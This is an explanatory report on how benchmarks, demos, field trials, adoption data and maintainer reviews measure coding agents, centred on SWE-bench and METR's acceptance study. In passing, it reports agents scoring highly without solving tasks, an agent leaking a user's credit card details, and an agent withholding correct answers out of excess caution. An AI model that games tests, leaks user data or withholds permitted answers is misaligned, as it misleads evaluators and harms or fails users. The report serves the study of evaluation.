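# Benchmarks, demos, field trials and adoption data as evidence about what AI agents can do

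## What it means to say that an AI agent can do a job

People in the software industry disagree about whether AI agents can do software engineering, and they tend to cite different kinds of evidence. These include test scores, launch videos, experiments on working programmers, and the number of companies that pay for the product.

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, taking actions towards a goal over many steps. The model writes an action, such as a command to run a program's tests. Software around the model, called the *harness* or *scaffold*, carries out the action and returns the result. The model then writes its next action, and the cycle repeats until the model stops or the budget runs out. The harness also supplies the tools, memory and instructions, so any result about an agent is a result about the model and harness together. *Harness, Scaffold, and the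 AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains these terms, which people in the field often mix up.

### Five questions in one sentence

Fixing a defect in a program is an ordinary software engineering task. Someone must find the cause, change the code and send the proposed change, called a *pull request*, to the maintainer, the person responsible for that code base. The maintainer reviews it and then merges or rejects it. Someone who says that agents cannot do this task might be answering any of five questions.

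1. Can an agent ever complete such a task? A single success is enough for a yes.
2. How often does it complete one? The answer is a rate, and it depends on which tasks go into the count. *Reliability*, meaning how consistently the agent succeeds when it repeats the same or similar tasks, belongs under this question too.
3. Would the maintainer accept its output? *Acceptance* means that the person responsible for the work would use the output as delivered.
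4. Do people get more done with it? The change in a person's speed or output that access to AI causes is called *uplift*, and it can be negative.
5. Do organisations use it, and do they gain from it?

An agent that has done a job once can do it only in the weakest sense of "can", and some philosophers would not use the word at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* recounts two examples from Anthony Kenny. A hopeless darts player hits the bull once in his life, and Kenny denies that he has the ability to do so because he could not do it again. Another person can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but cannot pick a red one on request or a black one on request. An agent is in the same position as the card-picker if it will fix some defect on a list of two hundred, but perhaps not the one that matters today.

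It is useful to know whether an agent can do a job at all, even if it does so unreliably. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that best-case performance gives early warning, since what an agent can do today under favourable conditions may soon be widespread. An app store operator wants to know about the first agent that can submit an app with almost no help, well before such agents are reliable. A firm considering giving its bug reports to an agent cares much more about how often the agent succeeds.

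An agent's failure to do a job also needs careful interpretation. The encyclopedia distinguishes general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, with no racquet, has the general ability to serve but not the specific one. A capable model with a badly built harness is in a similar position. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness and be little evidence of what the model can do.

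When AI helps people get more done, the uplift can be in speed or in value. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. Building it by hand would have taken them far longer, so the gain in speed is large, but the dashboard may add little value to the project.

### The kinds of evidence

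A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators run the same way on every system. It directly measures how often a system succeeds at those tasks under that rule. Success usually depends on the state of the world at the end of the run. In an example from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

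A *demonstration* shows an agent at work once or a few times, and the presenter chooses which attempts the audience sees. It shows whether the agent can ever do the task, provided the presenter is honest about how much help the agent had. An *open-world evaluation* tests the same thing more rigorously. Evaluators set one long task in a real or realistic setting, run it once or a few times, and judge it by reading what the agent did. In the first evaluation that Kapoor and colleagues ran, the agent had to build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review. They let people step in at obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, and ask evaluators to document each intervention. They also concede that such evaluations cannot rank agents, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do.

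A *field trial* is an experiment on people doing their own work, in which chance decides who gets the AI, or which tasks they may use it on. It answers the question about uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts measuring how access to AI changes human behaviour and performance with checking a model's outputs against a fixed test set, as a benchmark does. The paper also warns that "uplift" has no settled meaning. Some organisations use it for any increase in human performance, some mainly for the help that AI could give to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next.

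*Adoption data* are records or surveys of who uses agents, for what and how much. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), for example, drew on 20 in-depth interviews with groups that had deployed agents and a survey of 306 practitioners who were building them, then concentrated on 86 systems that had reached production or a pilot. Such data show whether organisations use agents. Determining whether they gain from them is harder, because it requires estimating what the same firms would have produced without the agents.

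No kind of evidence deals only with whether an agent's output is accepted. To find out, someone has to show the output to the person responsible and record their decision. A benchmark or a firm's records of merged pull requests can include that step, but neither necessarily does.

### One agent, five answers

Suppose a firm tries an agent on 100 small bugs, each of which would take one of its programmers an hour to fix. The agent's patches pass the automatic tests for 80 of the bugs. The maintainers merge 20 of those patches unchanged and want the other 60 rewritten, perhaps because a patch duplicates existing code or hides an error without removing its cause.

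The programmers spend six minutes describing each bug to the agent and fifteen reading its patch, or 2,100 minutes for the 100 bugs. They spend another 45 minutes rewriting each of 60 patches, or 2,700 minutes, and an hour on each of the 20 bugs the agent failed to fix, or 1,200 minutes. The total is 6,000 minutes, the same as without the agent. The firm still buys the agent because the licence is cheap compared with a salary, a competitor has an agent, and the managers expect the next version to be better.

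The agent can do the task in the sense that its work passes the tests 80 times in 100. The maintainers accept that work 20 times in 100, and its users save no time. The firm pays for the agent, but nobody there knows whether the firm has gained from it. An enthusiast who cites the test results, a sceptic who cites the acceptance rate and a salesman who cites the contract are all factually correct.

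An agent with a low success rate can still provide uplift. Let *T* be the time a task takes by hand, *c* the time it takes to ask the agent and check its work, and *p* the chance that the output is fit to use as delivered. If the person starts from scratch whenever the agent fails, the average time with the agent is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*, so trying the agent first saves time on average whenever *pT* is greater than *c*. For example, if a task takes eight hours by hand and the agent succeeds once in five attempts, *pT* is 96 minutes. If asking and checking take ten minutes, the user saves an average of 86 minutes per task. The saving depends heavily on *c*. An answer that a person can verify at a glance is worth requesting even from a poor agent, but a subtle change to a large code base may take nearly as long to check as to write.

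In early 2026, agents wrote a web browser at the software company Cursor and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) at Anthropic, and opinions on both projects diverged sharply. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this partly to the builders not specifying what they were measuring. The results were very impressive as a test of whether agents can work productively for long periods on a well-defined task, but people who wanted usable software were less impressed.

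### How evidence can mislead

Researchers in psychology, economics and medicine have long had names for the ways in which a sound-looking result can fail to support a claim.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the ability it claims to measure. Even a fairly marked written exam on traffic law is a poor measure of whether someone can park. The problem is acute for AI because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, nobody can measure a model's capability directly, as one can measure a person's height. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with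 the right answer. The task may be a poor test of the phenomenon, or the metric may be a poor measure of success at the task. The fictitious agent's score of 80 has high construct validity as a measure of making failing tests pass, but much lower validity as a measure of doing software engineering.

Comparing several benchmarks is a partial check on what they measure. Scores on benchmarks meant to test mathematical reasoning should correlate with one another to some degree, and more closely than they do with scores for unrelated abilities. This pattern is some evidence that the benchmarks measure the same thing, but weaker evidence that they measure the work an employer wants done.

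A study has *internal validity* if its result has the cause that the study assigns to it. A cold that clears up two days after a dose of syrup might have cleared up without the syrup. If a firm buys agents and reorganises its teams in the same quarter, researchers cannot separate the two effects from its output figures alone. Random assignment is the standard remedy, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists ways in which a trial of AI can still go wrong, including participants in the no-AI group secretly using it and vendors updating the model halfway through.

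A result has *external validity* if it holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it. A bread recipe that works at sea level can fail in the mountains. For agents, the setting includes the type of code, the users' experience and the model version, which can change within months.

A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises when the cases we observe differ systematically from the cases we care about. Gym members are fitter than their neighbours partly because fit people join gyms. Similarly, programmers who adopt agents early may be more productive than their colleagues for reasons unrelated to the agents. A sample of agents in production or pilot use, like the 86 systems in *Measuring Agents in Production*, can show much about how firms run agents but not how many attempts never reached either stage.

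These terms describe what can be wrong with a piece of evidence. The *likelihood ratio* expresses how much the evidence is worth: it is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. A wet street at dawn might be ten times as probable after a rainy night as after a dry one, which gives a ratio of ten in favour of rain. The ratio multiplies the odds one gave the claim beforehand:

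odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

An observation that is about as likely whether a claim is true or false has a ratio near one and barely changes the odds, however striking it looks. Suppose firms buy agents like the fictitious one with probability 0.9 if they save users time and 0.6 if they do not. A purchase has a ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability that the agent saves time from 50 to 60 per cent. A field trial that finds no saving might have probability 0.1 if the agent saves time and 0.8 if it does not. That ratio of one to eight would lower the probability from 50 to about 11 per cent. How strong a piece of evidence is depends on the claim being tested. The same trial result would hardly affect the claim that the agent fixes most small bugs, because users might well save no time whether or not it does.

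### METR's comparison of the evidence

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers about what they thought they gained from AI, and described how it thinks the sources of evidence complement one another.

| Evidence | Strengths, according to METR | Weaknesses, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Standardised; easy to repeat; fairly cheap to run once they exist | Expensive to build; may overstate what agents do in the wild; hard to translate into the quantities people care about; may cover only work that is cheap to grade |
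| Randomized trials | Careful control; perhaps high external validity | Very expensive; results also hard to translate |
| Data from wide deployment | Very large; relatively cheap; wide range of tasks | Selection effects; often hard to reason about |
| Surveys | Cheap and broad; can reach questions that other methods cannot | People struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately |

METR wrote the list to explain why a survey was worth running, but it openly describes surveys' faults and has also run trials and benchmarks. It rates trials most favorably. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is more cautious about their external validity and would treat a single trial as informative about one configuration of people, tasks and model. The two positions are compatible if METR means trials on people's real work, which are closer to ordinary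 conditions than a short laboratory exercise, though their results go out of date just as quickly when the models change.

The comparison leaves out demonstrations, open-world evaluations and acceptance. There is wide agreement that benchmarks are not enough. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, holds that they cannot substitute for assessment in real settings, such as controlled pilots or monitored trials with real users. METR worries in particular that benchmark results overstate what agents do in practice. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can either overstate or understate an agent's abilities. A task precise enough for automatic scoring is also precise enough for developers to train on, which inflates scores, while an agent that could have done the work may fail because a CAPTCHA blocked it.

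## How a coding benchmark produces a score, and how the score can mislead

SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, consists of problems that programmers have reported and fixed in public software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept pull requests that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an *issue* (a public bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each fix and dropped any pull request in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, each with an issue to resolve, a known solution, and tests for checking other solutions.

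### One task from start to finish

One of the tasks comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The function used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The user's report includes a few lines of code that reproduce the crash.

The evaluator gives the agent the text of the report and a copy of SymPy's code base as it stood before the fix. Excluding tests, the average code base in SWE-bench has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and the average human fix adds or removes 33 lines, so much of the job is finding where to make the change. The agent searches and edits the code. When the agent stops, the evaluator saves its changes as a *patch*, a list of lines to add and remove.

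The evaluator then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. The *fail-to-pass* tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. For `kernS`, the test checks that the function now returns `2*x/(x-1)` for the input in the report. The *pass-to-pass* tests passed before the fix and must still pass, which guards against patches that break something else. The typical task has about 50 of these.

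An agent resolves a task only if every test in both groups passes. There is no partial credit, so a patch that stops the crash but breaks an unrelated function earns the same zero as an empty patch. The final score is the percentage of tasks resolved:

score = 100 × (tasks resolved ÷ tasks attempted)

No person reads the patch at any point.

### How OpenAI made the Verified subset

This way of marking works only if the report and the tests describe the same problem. Often they do not, because different people wrote them for different purposes. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they had missed something. The maintainers decided to retire the setting with a warning. The hidden test checks for the exact wording of that warning, so an agent that sensibly made the setting work would fail.

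OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this example and describes the company's remedy. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the report was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that at least one developer rated 2 or 3 on either measure, as well as tasks with other serious faults, which eliminated 68.3 per cent of the tasks. From the roughly 540 that remained, it kept as many of the longer ones as possible and drew the rest at random to make a set of 500, SWE-bench Verified.

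The developers also estimated that 196 of the 500 repairs would take a programmer under 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. A high score on Verified therefore mostly reflects success on short repairs to well-known Python projects.

### From 2 per cent to 97 per cent

In October 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96 per cent of the original tasks. The researchers used a keyword search to pick files from the code base, gave them to the model and asked for a patch, so the model was not working as an agent. In one setting they checked, almost half of the searches found none of the files that needed changing. When the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.8 per cent of the tasks.

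Scores on Verified reached 80.9 per cent by February 2026. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard had Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0 per cent, DeepSeek V4 Pro second with 96.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol third with 96.2. All three ran in the same simple harness, Mini-SWE-agent. The gap between first and third is four of the 500 tasks. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks on many companies' models, now lists Verified among its archived tests.

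Better models account for only part of the rise from 1.96 to 97.0. The later figure also comes from a cleaner set of tasks, and from models that can explore the code, try things out, and may have seen the answers.

### Answers in the training data

The fixes in SWE-bench are on public websites, and companies train their models on public code, so a model may have seen the test questions or answers in training. This is called *contamination*. Jimenez and colleagues looked for it in 2023 by comparing results on older tasks with results on newer ones, which models were less likely to have seen. Most models did about equally well on both. Given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.87 per cent of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23 per cent of the later ones. Because models resolved so few tasks in either group, the comparison was unlikely to have detected moderate memorisation.

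OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) provides much more direct evidence. In its experiment, GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified problem. GPT-5 had the correct fix and 15 turns to draw details of the task out of the other model. A separate model graded how much detail the answers contained, and for the strongest cases another check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Each of the three models could reproduce the human fix or the wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the new rule for valid usernames in Django, a framework for building websites, and the line numbers of the change.

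A model that can recite an answer may still have solved the problem without relying on memory. OpenAI's best evidence that memory affects scores is a different Django task, whose tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that is not explicitly requested in the report. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django introduced `edit_only` around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

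OpenAI concludes that gains on Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training. Its published evidence doesn't fully support this, because it shows that all three companies' models are contaminated but not how many points the contamination adds.

Tests on private code limit how much of a model's success memory can explain. The data company Snowflake built 65 tasks from its own merged pull requests, nearly all from a private code base, and marks solutions with hidden tests, as SWE-bench does. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that Claude Opus 5, running in one of the company's own harnesses, solved 62 of the 65 in at least one of three tries. That would be very unlikely if models passed such tests mainly by recalling published fixes.

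### Faulty tests

For its February 2026 analysis, OpenAI also had at least six experienced engineers independently review each of the 138 Verified problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 problems (59.4 per cent).

The most common fault, found in 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, was that the tests required a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, a user asks for diagrams to include the types that programmers declare. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human author chose and that does not appear in the user's report. A solution that works but doesn't have a function with that name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered behaviour that was missing from the task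 description. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three bugs and its tests cover all three, but the agent gets the report of only one.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, not to all 500. OpenAI picked those problems because a strong model had trouble with them, and tests that reject correct work are one cause of such trouble, so the sample was bound to contain a larger share of these faults than the full set. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, so its audit shows only that at least 82 of the 500, or 16.4 per cent, are faulty. Even that minimum is well above the error rate of 5 to 10 per cent that the research institute Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still gives that estimate beside its current rating of the benchmark, "Flawed".

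In February OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation. In July OpenAI withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 of the public tasks as suspect. AI agents that could run the code then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher who made the final decisions judged 200 to be broken. A separate review, in which five engineers checked each flagged task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the public tasks are broken.

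| | Verified, February 2026 | Pro (public), July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that reviewers examined closely | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks they judged faulty | 82 | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the tasks examined | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole set | at least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

Pro looks worse in both of the last two rows, which compare the benchmarks on the same basis, although the two audits selected suspect tasks in different ways. Comparing 59.4 per cent with 30 per cent makes Pro look sounder, but those percentages are calculated on different bases. The 30 per cent could also be too low, because the audit did not look more closely at the 445 tasks that passed the filter.

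Tests can also be too lenient. In the July audit, for 9.4 per cent of the Pro tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents found this fault in only 4.1 per cent. The February audit was poorly suited to finding it, because lenient tests make problems easier to pass and OpenAI had selected problems that were hard for o3. Even a thorough test checks only what the code does, and METR (2026) found that maintainers would not merge many of the patches that pass. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports audits showing that agents can get high marks on some benchmarks without solving the tasks.

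Scores on both benchmarks are now higher than one would expect from the audits. If the 82 faulty Verified problems were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6 per cent, but Claude Opus 5 scored 97 per cent. Assuming that Vals AI ran all 500 problems with the original tests, the model failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. On Pro, the best score had reached 80.3 per cent by the time of the July audit. Even using the lower count of broken tasks, that score includes at least 56 passes on broken tasks.

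A model may pass a task that reviewers judged faulty for several reasons. It may remember the original fix or guess well how a project's programmers name things. On Pro, the tests for some of the broken tasks are too weak. The reviewers may also have been too strict about what counts as a serious fault. Nobody has published the data that would separate these explanations. Until someone does, differences within the last 15 points or so on Verified are poor evidence that one model is better at programming than another.

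### Practice on similar problems

A company can keep every benchmark answer out of its training data and still train a model on thousands of similar problems, each with a report, a code base and hidden tests. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 training examples from 37 other projects with their benchmark, to help people improve open models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that leading evaluation platforms such as Harbor now also serve for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Keeping some tasks secret does not help much if they closely resemble the ones the model was trained on.

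A model that has become good at fixing bugs through practice has a real skill, so such practice is not cheating. But it weakens the score's construct validity as a measure of software engineering in general. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) lists things that SWE-bench leaves out, including a company's private libraries and its team's conventions, and argues that scores therefore rise faster than results in ordinary work. That is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece and offers no data.

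Results on private code are mixed. Snowflake's main code base has 63,000 source files, excluding tests, about 20 times as many as the average project in SWE-bench, and most of it is in Java and C++. Agents still passed 80 per cent of attempts at Java-only changes, but only 55 per cent when a change involved both languages. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports much lower scores on code that the company licensed from other firms, with tasks such as correcting billing or calculating taxes. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, scored 38.8 per cent.

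Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so a single unusually hard one can move the score by up to ten points, and Specific Labs chose which tasks to include. The difference between 97 and 38.8 per cent is therefore not a reliable measure of how much public benchmarks inflate ability. Snowflake's results also show that agents can do well on code they have not seen. Together, the two tests suggest that the type of change matters more than whether the code is private.

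### The harness and the budget

The same model can get very different scores with different harnesses. In 2024, OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier set of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7 per cent with an early system that retrieved files for the model to 28.3 per cent with CodeR, an agent harness.

Suppose a model scores 60 per cent in a harness that evaluators use for every company's models, and 95 per cent in one that its own developer designed. Both scores are legitimate. The 60 is suitable for comparing the model with others tested in the same harness, and the 95 indicates what the model can do with a good harness. It would be a mistake to compare the 95 with another model's score in the common harness, or to describe the 35-point difference as progress.

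Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, measured harness effects more systematically, running agents 21,730 times with nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a harness made for coding beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons with the same model. They also checked results others had published for the nine benchmarks, and found at least four of their models tested in the same harness for only two of them, so readers who compare published scores are often comparing harnesses as well.

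The choice of harness does not always have a large effect on the score. When Snowflake ran Claude Opus 5 in four harnesses, the pass rates matched and the main difference was cost. Snowflake makes two of the four, including the cheapest, but it has no obvious reason to invent a tie on accuracy. Perhaps the harness matters less when a strong model can already do the tasks.

Evaluators also limit how many *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, an agent may use before it must hand in its work, and this limit can affect the score. Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026 and saw scores on Verified improve significantly. It made the changes together, so the result does not show how much the higher token limit contributed. A higher limit may not help, since in 21 of 36 comparisons in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper, setting a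 model to reason more left its accuracy the same or lowered it.

The number of tasks also varies. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 Verified problems because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI calculates that its omissions could shift a score by at most 3.2 points and expects the real effect to be far smaller. A 3.2-point shift would matter little in a comparison between 60 and 80 per cent, but the top three models on Vals AI's list are within 0.8 points of each other.

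### When scores are too low

Most of these problems make agents look better than they are, but some make them look worse. The clearest evidence of this comes from the making of Verified. GPT-4o scored 16 per cent on the original SWE-bench and 33.2 per cent on Verified, the cleaned-up subset. OpenAI found that scores rose at each level of estimated difficulty, so the increase was not just due to Verified's larger share of easy tasks, and faults in the original test accounted for much of GPT-4o's apparent lack of ability.

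Agents also run into obstacles that have little to do with the skill being tested. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* runs on three of the benchmarks, agents met a barrier such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The barriers did not necessarily cause all of those failures, because agents often recover from errors and some would have failed anyway. Instructions can also keep an agent from giving a correct answer. On AssistantBench, a test of web research in which agents are told not to guess, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found enough information to answer correctly but left the answer blank because it was not certain.

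An evaluator with hundreds of tasks cannot spend much on each. Vals AI paid $1.29 per task for Claude Opus 5 on Verified, while the C compiler that agents wrote at Anthropic cost about $20,000. At that price, a benchmark of 500 such projects would cost about $10 million, too much to spend on every new model. A standard score also usually counts one attempt per task with no human help, but someone with an important job might let the agent try several times and help it when it gets stuck. A benchmark average is therefore a poor guide to the best-case performance that Kapoor and colleagues look to for early warning.

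A benchmark also can't show much further improvement once agents solve nearly all of its tasks. With only 15 failures left on Verified, a much better model could gain at most three percentage points.

The two kinds of error do not cancel out. A manager who expects an agent to clear 97 per cent of the firm's backlog because it scored 97 per cent on Verified will probably be disappointed. If a regulator takes a low score as proof that no agent can do a task, a group with a better harness and more money may surprise them by getting an agent to do it.

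### Why people still use benchmarks

At Vals AI's price, running Claude Opus 5 on all 500 Verified problems costs about $645, and each problem takes around ten minutes. The 21,730 runs in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Benchmarks are far cheaper and easier to repeat than any experiment on working programmers, so evaluators can afford to test every new model and others can check the results.

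Benchmarks also allow fair comparisons between models if evaluators hold everything else fixed. CAIS therefore runs every model in the same harness, Terminus-2. SWE-bench has a separate "Bash Only" ranking for comparing models, because its full leaderboard also includes systems that make several attempts and review their own work.

A benchmark score carries some information about work the benchmark did not cover. Microsoft's article claims it carries none, but also suggests using scores to rule out weak models and to notice when a new version has got worse. A model that resolves 30 per cent of short, well-described bugs in famous projects is unlikely to do well on bugs in obscure ones, so a low score is good evidence against it. A high score is much weaker evidence in a model's favour. When every leading model scores above 95 per cent, a high score barely helps to predict which will work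 best at a particular firm.

Microsoft recommends that firms compare models on five to ten of their own typical tasks. This takes little work and removes the mismatch between the benchmark's code and harness and the firm's own, but so few tasks can reveal only large differences between models. Snowflake applies the idea more rigorously, with 65 tasks. Before using a task, the company checks that the code passes the tests with the real fix and fails them without it. It then runs 11 automatic checks on the task and reviews it for weaknesses.

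*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard include an audit trail with the results of audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful for Verified, since it would show how much of a model's lead comes from problems that reviewers consider faulty. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* recommends that evaluators also analyse the logs of what agents did, since very different behaviour can receive the same score. On a web benchmark, for example, an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details both score zero.

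Scale AI appears to have responded to the criticism of Pro. According to Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, Scale AI released a second version in September 2026 with 642 validated public tasks, 89 fewer than the first. OpenAI had judged at least 200 of the original tasks broken, so Scale AI has presumably repaired or replaced many of them, or disagrees with OpenAI about which ones were broken.

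## Whether work that passes automatic tests would be accepted

A maintainer had to accept each of the original fixes in SWE-bench, but the benchmark judges agents' patches only by tests. In March 2026 METR asked maintainers of some of the same projects whether they would merge agents' patches, and concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

### How METR ran the study

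METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR assumed in its main analysis that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, so it used the 31 failed patches only to check that assumption. The check mostly supported it, although the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for one of 27 issues.

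The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally work, in private copies of the projects as they stood when each issue was open. METR did not tell them who or what had written a patch, although some may have guessed from the style. Each reviewer saw several solutions to the same issue, so METR checked whether reviewers became harsher or more lenient with repetition, and found no sign of either.

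Two of METR's choices favoured the agents. It removed leftover debugging files from their patches, and it asked reviewers to overlook missing tests, which maintainers would normally expect contributors to supply.

### Correcting for strict reviewers

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that had originally resolved the issues. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers now accepted only 68 per cent of them. They judged the average human patch to be about 90 per cent of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over details on which maintainers differ.

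An agent should not lose marks for strictness that human authors face too, so METR divides each acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate ÷ 0.68

If the maintainers would merge an agent's patches for 34 per cent of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 0.68 = 50 per cent. An adjusted rate of 100 per cent would mean that the maintainers would merge the agent's patches as often as the human authors' patches. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

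Averaged over the five models, the test score was 34.9 points above the raw acceptance rate and 24.2 points above the adjusted one. These gaps imply that, out of 100 tasks, the agents passed the tests on roughly 58, and the maintainers would have merged the patches for about 23, or 33 after the adjustment. The maintainers would therefore have refused about 60 per cent of the test-passing patches before the adjustment and 42 per cent after it.

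The adjustment depends on only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty this creates. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 42 and 62 per cent. Even if the true rate were 55 per cent, the average gap between test results and maintainers' decisions would be about 16 points.

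### Why the maintainers refused patches

The maintainers gave a main reason for each patch they rejected. Some patches worked but fell short on *code quality* because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others solved the issue but broke something else. The most serious complaint was a failure of *core functionality*, meaning that the patch passed the tests but did not properly fix the bug.

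The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall, but reviewers also found more core failures among its test-passing patches. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers refused a large share of the extra patches for poor code quality, so acceptance rose little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

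Acceptance also seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. METR considers this weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the trend comes from only five models. When METR left out GPT-5, which had not been the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance appeared to improve faster than test scores. The gap between acceptance and test scores is much more robust than the difference in their trends. It appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest.

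The study includes no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97 per cent on Verified. If maintainers accepted its test-passing patches as often as human-written ones, its adjusted acceptance would also be 97 per cent. If they accepted them at the average rate for METR's five models, it would be about 56 per cent. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects such gaps to close quickly. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports his argument that even a tenfold gap does not last long when capabilities double every three to six months. He may be right, but his argument assumes that acceptance rises as fast as other measures of capability, and METR's trend data are too noisy to show whether it does.

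### Why agents are not "half as able"

The reviewers refused 32 per cent of human-written patches that had already fixed real bugs. So even if maintainers would refuse half of the agents' passing work, that would not show that agents are only half as able as their scores suggest. By the same reasoning, the people who wrote those patches would be about a third less able than their record suggests.

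A rejected patch may also contain most of the work needed for an acceptable one. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller forerunner of the maintainer study, illustrates this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the hidden tests in 38 per cent of its runs. METR staff read 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the hidden tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

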